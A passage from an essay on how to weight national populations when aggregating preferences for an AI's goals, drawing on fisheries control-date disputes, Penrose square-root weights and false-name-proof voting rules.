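A past date deters governments only if they believe it will not change. Suppose the state of 100 million thinks there is a 20% chance that negotiators will replace a past date with one ten years in the future. Doubling births for those ten years would then gain it an expected 0.2 × 0.120, or 0.024 percentage points. That is three times what it would gain from ten years of a successful baby bonus if the future date were certain.

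The whiting control date came under this kind of pressure. Planning took so long that the quotas did not begin until 2011, and by then some companies were catching or processing much more fish than in 2003. Several sued to make the later years count. Regulators replied that if they kept announcing dates and abandoning them, the next announcement would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". They also thought it unfair to reward owners who had ignored the warning at the expense of those who had heeded it.

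A judge initially ruled against the regulators because they had applied the cutoff date inconsistently. They had stopped counting boats' whiting catches in 2003, but had counted processors' work through 2004 and catches of some overfished species through 2006. The regulators spent a year considering alternatives, which would have moved between 6.3% and 17.4% of the quota for boats delivering to shore. Each alternative would have reduced the quota of more permits than it increased. The regulators kept the original dates and the courts upheld that decision, although the appeals court doubted that fishing in 2003 could still count as "present participation" in 2010.

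Other control dates have been less firm. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* notice for boats without limited permits named 5 November 1999, but seven years later the council announced a new date, 13 September 2006, for the same group. The charter boats had a 2016 control date before regulators added the 2023 one, and under the notice their council may use either, choose another or do nothing. Regulators still find such warnings useful, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (2025) announced one for charter boats that catch summer flounder and several other species. But an owner who knew this history might well buy a boat and hope that the date would move.

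A date for an AI would probably face more pressure than the whiting date did. World population grew by 10.2% between 2015 and 2025, so every country that grew faster would gain if negotiators moved the date from 2015 to 2025. Those countries would also have more people with a stake in moving it. The excluded children would have a much better case than the fishing companies because, unlike the companies, they had never ignored a warning. Their number would grow with each year of delay, as the number of excluded residents did in New Caledonia. American fishing companies had to accept their courts' decision, but no court has comparable power over every government.

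The World Bank handles an old cutoff date by counting again and including the grown children of eligible families. This is reasonably safe for a dam project, where the concern is outsiders moving in, but in a count for an AI, having children is one way a group could inflate its numbers.

An early agreement would be easier to reach. Arbital compares agreeing on CEV to two scientists agreeing on how to measure the mass of an electron when they disagree about what it is, and notes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. Governments might also be more willing to accept a date before they know whose populations will grow fastest. Requiring many governments to consent to any change would help keep the date fixed, as long as whoever ran the AI could not change it alone.

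### Square-root weights

Changing the weights could reduce the gain without excluding anyone. Under state-block weighting, each state could be weighted by the square root of its population. Lionel Penrose proposed this for international bodies in 1946 because a voter's chance of deciding an election within a country is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters.

If a state's weight were the square root of its population, a state of 100 million would have a weight of 10,000. Ten million more people would raise that to about 10,488, an increase of 4.9%, compared with 10% if weight were proportional to population. To double its weight, the state would need 300 million more people.

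It could double its weight much more cheaply by splitting into four. Four states of 25 million would each have a weight of 5,000, for a total of 20,000. In general, if a state with n people divides into m equal parts, their combined weight is

m × √(n/m) = √m × √n.

If a state's weight is the square root of its population, splitting it into m equal states multiplies its total weight by √m. A state of 100 million people that split into a hundred states of one million each would have ten times its original weight without any population growth. If the new governments kept cooperating, little might change except the list of signatories to the agreement.

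The rule also gives small states more weight for each person they add. An extra million people add about 50 to the weight of a state of 100 million, but 414 to that of a state of one million. Two allies of those sizes could therefore increase their combined weight by re-registering a million of the larger state's citizens as citizens of the smaller one.

Other formulas have similar problems. If each state had one vote, a state could quadruple its influence by splitting into four. If weight rose faster than population, states would gain by merging. Weight in exact proportion to population is the only formula based on population alone that rewards neither, but it gives full credit for every extra person. An agreement could use square roots and recognize only states that existed on some earlier date, but its drafters would have to justify excluding new countries that had separated for good reasons.

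### Voting rules that ignore extra names

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in online voting, where one person can open several accounts and vote from each. They call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting extra votes.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) worked out every rule that is false-name-proof, never makes a voter regret taking part, and treats all options alike. Such a rule can sometimes ignore the votes and pick an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a fair coin between them if even one voter disagrees.

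The reason is easiest to see with two options, A and B, when each already has at least one vote. If a second vote for A raised A's chance of winning, a supporter of A could gain by voting twice. If it lowered A's chance, a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. The second vote must therefore change nothing, and the same is true of every later vote. The result must then be the same as with one vote on each side, so a rule that treats A and B alike must give each a 50% chance.

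Such a rule would remove any gain from adding people, but it would also ignore how many people really supported each outcome. If eight billion people wanted to avoid extinction and one person wanted to cause it, the AI would toss a coin.

### When extra names cost something

Extra identities usually take some money or effort to create. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, used this to give numbers a role again. Let c be the cost of one extra vote, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have some support, the option with more votes wins with probability

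1/2 + c × (its lead),

up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives it a 65% chance, and a lead of four makes it certain to win. An extra vote never pays, because it raises the chance of winning by at most c and costs c. In large electorates, close results are rare, so the majority almost always wins. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) later extended the approach to other kinds of costs, including small ones.

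But the cost would have to be large compared with the prize. Suppose a government values deciding the AI's goals at $100 trillion, and each extra birth costs it $50,000. Then c is only 0.0000000005, and a side with 100 million more people would have a 55% chance of winning. It would need a lead of a billion to be certain of winning. If the government could invent a person for a dollar, a lead of 100 million would give it almost exactly a 50% chance.

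People who share the cost can also defeat the rule. With c at 0.15 and two votes on each side, the two supporters of A could agree to cast one extra vote each. That would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.30 for each of them at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that prevents such deals, but it responds much less to the number of votes on each side. If c is 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a large electorate wins only about 57% of the time.

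A government can spread the cost of extra births over all its taxpayers, and allied governments can divide it further. The rule that resists manipulation by groups is therefore the more relevant one for an AI. Under that rule, even a very large majority might have little better than an even chance of getting the outcome it prefers.

### Real people and false names

Checking identities is a more practical defense against false names, and Conitzer also proposed using some checks to remove the incentive to create them. A good check would expose a person an official had invented, but it wouldn't address a baby born to gain influence, because the baby is a real person.

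Someone who creates a false name also fully controls its vote, while a child may grow up to disagree with the government that paid for the birth. Copied digital minds could vote exactly as their creator wants, but they might have interests of their own.

Ignoring a false name harms nobody, but a child has to live in whatever future the AI helps to create. An agreement could give children born after the date the same legal protection and share of wealth as everyone else without changing their country's influence over the AI's goals. If the AI held each child's share in trust until adulthood, neither the government nor the parents could take it.
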